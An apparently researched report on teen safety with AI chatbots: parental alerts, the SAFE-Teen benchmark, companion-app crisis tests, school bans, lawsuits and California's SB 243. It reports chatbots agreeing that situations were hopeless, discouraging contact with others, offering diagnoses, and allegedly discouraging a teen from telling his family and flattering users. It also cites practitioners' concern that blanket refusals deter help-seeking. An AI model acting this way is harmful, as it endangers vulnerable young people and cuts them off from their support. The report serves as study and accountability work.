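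Some parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots, so they don't know there is anything to control. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reported Pew's finding that 64 percent of US teenagers use chatbots, while 51 percent of parents say theirs do. Even if every parent who said yes was right, about one teenage user in five (13 ÷ 64) has a parent who doesn't know or isn't sure.

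Parents who know about parental controls may prefer to supervise in other ways. The Family Online Safety Institute found that families were more likely to have household rules about devices than to use technical controls. A rule against phones in the bedroom can limit late-night conversations with any chatbot, including those without parental controls.

### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts

Parents who link accounts can't rely on getting an alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, so the institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

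Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) also reported that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the assessment's 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. The ratio of two alerts to 450 prompts may exaggerate the problem, because one alert could cover a whole conversation, and a message that calls for a helpline number doesn't always justify contacting a parent. The newly linked accounts are stronger evidence, since some of their conversations lasted up to an hour.

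OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It also said that linking accounts can take several hours while it checks that the adult is the parent, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and it had still received no alerts. According to OpenAI's help page, alerts may take "up to a few hours" to start, so the delay might explain some of the failures. But a parent who links accounts during a crisis might not get an alert in time.

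The institute also found that after teen mode launched, ChatGPT failed to offer a crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted one. It rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Some of the institute's funding comes from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, though it says they have no control over its findings. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media had called the controls "a good starting point" when OpenAI launched them a year earlier.

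Better alerts wouldn't suit every family. Many teenagers fear that telling a professional about self-harm will lead to a call to their parents, and some may stop confiding in a chatbot for the same reason. An alert to a violent parent could make things worse for the child.

### SAFE-Teen: 18 chatbots and a prompt about age

A vendor can also change how the chatbot itself responds. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by testing 18 chatbot configurations with and without standing instructions about teenage users. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and write 106 scenarios, which the team turned into 983 versions by varying how the teenager behaved, such as whether they accepted or refused an offer of help. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each.

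Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the conversations against 22 criteria. Fourteen deal with acute harm and include checking for immediate danger when someone mentions suicide. Six set medical limits, such as not diagnosing an illness, and two cover romance and emotional dependence. The grader applied only the criteria relevant to each conversation and marked each one as a pass or a fail, though most criteria also allowed a partial pass. A chatbot that failed a criterion in any version of a scenario was counted as failing it for the whole scenario.

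The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the time without the added instructions and 24.9 percent with them. Every configuration improved, but all still failed sometimes. The table's totals for individual models are sums of the study's counts.

| Chatbot | Acute harm, without the prompt | Acute harm, with it | All criteria, without | All criteria, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 configurations | 37.1% | 24.5% | 43.3% | 24.9% |
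| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.5% | 10.5% | 31.5% | 13.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum reasoning | 15.4% | 12.7% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 23.0% | 18.1% | 24.4% | 17.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal reasoning | 33.5% | 19.8% | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 25.6% | 11.3% | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 51.8% | 48.5% | 61.1% | 43.6% |

The prompt included the user's age and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, avoid romantic roleplay and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a vendor passed on only the user's age.

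The instructions worked best on behaviour they specifically mentioned. The failure rate on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, though most replies were still only partly adequate. The failure rate in responding to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. Even with the instructions, chatbots wrongly offered mental health diagnoses in 60 percent of the scenarios where the issue arose, and did so more often when the teenager kept asking.

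The results also bear on whether free users, who get Luna by default, have a less safe product than people on plans with Sol. Sol without the prompt failed less often than Luna with it. But the Sol model tested was newer and used maximum reasoning, which is more than a subscriber would normally get. Meta's Muse Spark gives a cleaner comparison because the same model was tested at two levels of reasoning. With the teen prompt, more reasoning cut its failures roughly in half. A vendor that saves money by limiting reasoning on its free model may therefore make it less safe for teenagers.

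All these figures depend on an AI grader. On the 58 judgements where the grader and most clinicians agreed that a criterion applied, the grader's ratings of the chatbot matched the clinicians' only moderately well, and the clinicians often disagreed with one another. The improvement with the prompt is more reliable than any single failure rate, because the same grader marked both sets of conversations. Mock and colleagues tested the models without the filters and other protections in apps such as ChatGPT, so a real teen mode could do better or worse.

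### Companion apps and general chatbots in simulated crises

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available products, including whatever safeguards their makers had added. The team, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, simulated 960 conversations with people in a suicidal crisis. Two of the six simulated users were teenagers, a boy and a girl. Half the conversations involved suicidal thoughts and half a specific plan.

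An AI judge checked each reply and flagged harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. For the teenage users with suicidal thoughts but no plan, the averages were 10.6 and 4.2.

Grok 4.3 considerably raised the average for general chatbots, which would be about 2.7 flags per conversation without it. Grok averaged 12.0 flags, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. It usually recognised the crisis, but 82.5 percent of its conversations still had at least five flags. So a parent who bans companion apps but allows general chatbots would not avoid all the worst results.

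OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled the conversations, and it may have been biased towards GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used but did not check its labels. The tests took place months after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, so the Character.AI results show what might happen to an adult, or to a teenager whom the app had mistaken for an adult.

### What a default can do that a parent can't

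A parent can turn off ChatGPT's image generator but can't change how it answers a child who mentions self-harm. OpenAI can change that answer for every user it identifies as a teenager, including those whose parents don't know they use a chatbot. Unlike a parent, it can also switch a conversation to a more careful model partway through, as it has done for users in distress.

Parents often know things that the vendor doesn't, such as a child's history of anorexia or a recent death in the family. They can also talk to the child or take them to a doctor. But none of this helps if the parent never learns that something is wrong.

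A stricter default may not be safer, however. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed chatbot replies to 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers and therapists. The practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about the situation and guide the child towards a trusted person. Cha and colleagues warn that a refusal can discourage a young person who was already reluctant to ask for help. A mistake in a vendor's default would affect millions of children at once.

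### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

A school district can act for hundreds of thousands of children without buying anything. The two largest US districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Education Week asked in its headline whether districts could really ban a technology that was working its way into everything.

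A district can block chatbot websites fairly well on its own laptops and wireless network, and both cities already restrict phones during the school day. At home, a student can open a free account on a personal phone and use it for homework. Teachers may not notice, and software meant to detect AI writing sometimes flags work that students wrote themselves. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 but dropped that ban four months later.

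New York's 2020 ban on Zoom in schools gave the city more leverage than school bans on chatbots do. An online class has to meet on one platform, so Zoom lost whole classes at once when the city told its schools to stop using it. Students can use a chatbot on their own, so its vendor may keep many of them as users despite a school ban. So far there is no public sign that any chatbot company has changed its product in response to the new bans.

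AI companies want schools to use their products, because students and teachers who get used to a product may keep using it and later pay for it. In November 2025 OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT free to teachers in US schools until June 2027. It includes administrator controls, and OpenAI does not train its models on teachers' data by default. Google includes Gemini in its free software for schools.

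These offers give schools better terms than students get on their own. A district that accepts one can set rules for its accounts and hold the vendor to a contract. But after a few years of free use, it may face the same problem at renewal as the federal agencies that bought ChatGPT for $1. A district that bans chatbots avoids that problem, but its students may keep using personal accounts under consumer terms.

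New York and Los Angeles could use the bans to bargain, by allowing only chatbots that meet standards for crisis referral and data protection. Vendors would have a reason to comply, because an approved product would gain many future customers. The protections might still end when students logged out of their school accounts.

### Lawsuits without a contract

Courts can hear claims over a chatbot even when nobody has paid for it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot and failed to protect him. Her main claims were negligence and defective design, which don't require the injured person to have paid for the product.

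In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The families avoided a long trial by settling, but no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his family and had given him information about suicide methods. He was using GPT-4o, and the complaint also cited the model's tendency to agree with users. The New York Times reported that Raine had a paid account, so his case isn't strictly one of free access, but a $20 subscription gave his family no power to negotiate over safety.

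OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its standard terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

### Which changes followed which pressure

The companies often made changes soon after a lawsuit or an official inquiry:

| Change | Date | What came shortly before | Strength of the link |
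|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | Garcia's suit, then a second suit in Texas | Moderate |
| OpenAI promises parental controls | August 2025 | The Raines' suit | Strong |
| OpenAI launches the controls | September 2025 | The suit, the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate hearing | Strong for the combined pressure |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | October–November 2025 | More suits, the FTC inquiry and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors | Strong for the combined pressure |
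| OpenAI starts age prediction | January 2026 | The same pressure on OpenAI, and its plans for an adult mode | Moderate |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | A year of suits and criticism | Weak for any single cause |

OpenAI's promise of parental controls has the clearest link to a single event, the Raines' lawsuit. OpenAI first announced the plan on the day the Raines sued, and Quartz connected the two. The company may already have been working on such controls, but the suit probably made it announce them sooner.

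OpenAI faced pressure from both the Senate and state attorneys general before it launched the controls. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* noted that OpenAI set out more of its plans for teenagers on the day of the Senate hearing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its corporate restructuring. That September, they wrote to the company about the deaths, and OpenAI said they had helped inform its approach to the controls.

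Character.AI made the largest concession. It said it had ended open-ended chat, its main feature, for minors after news reports and questions from regulators. Minors made up less than a tenth of its users by stated age. A company would be unlikely to give up that much without pressure, but the lawsuits, the inquiry and the bill came too close together to tell which mattered most.

OpenAI might have built its age prediction system even without the lawsuits. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* points out that the company needed to identify minors before it could offer adults a mode with fewer restrictions.

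None of these changes depended on a large customer threatening to leave. The families had little to withdraw as customers, but they could make the companies pay damages, disclose internal documents and defend themselves in public. This fits the view that mass use creates power outside the market, though the families could bring these suits only after a child had died.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

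A lawsuit has less force when the company can't pay. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Lawsuits may have contributed, but the company also faced much larger competitors, and its founders had returned to Google in 2024. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to compete with its other creditors.

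It also turned users' conversations into something the company could sell. Users had told Character.AI's characters about their loneliness, relationships and mental health, mostly on free accounts. Unlike an organisation with a contract, they had only the company's privacy policy to protect them. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of the chats.

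In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue and that users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general probably deserve some credit for that exception. It covers only minors the company has identified, so the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still go to the buyer.

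In this kind of sale, the buyer usually takes over a company's assets without most of its old liabilities. The buyer may therefore avoid paying for past harm, but it must follow current law.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies whether or not the user pays. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

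Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family has to prove only that the operator broke one of these rules and that this caused an injury, not that the whole product was defective. The law also lets families sue before a death, when a wrongful death suit isn't possible.

The law requires less than some campaigners wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He feared that bill would effectively ban minors from using such products. Sixteen days after he signed the law, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chat for minors, which the law did not require.

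Many of the extra duties apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which could discourage a company from finding out. Age prediction makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance, but the teenagers it misses may still go without these protections. The law may also not cover chatbots used only for work or customer service, and a company could argue that a general assistant such as ChatGPT is not a companion.

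From July 2027, operators must report the number of crisis referrals they made each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports must not identify users, so parents won't learn from them whether their child was in danger.
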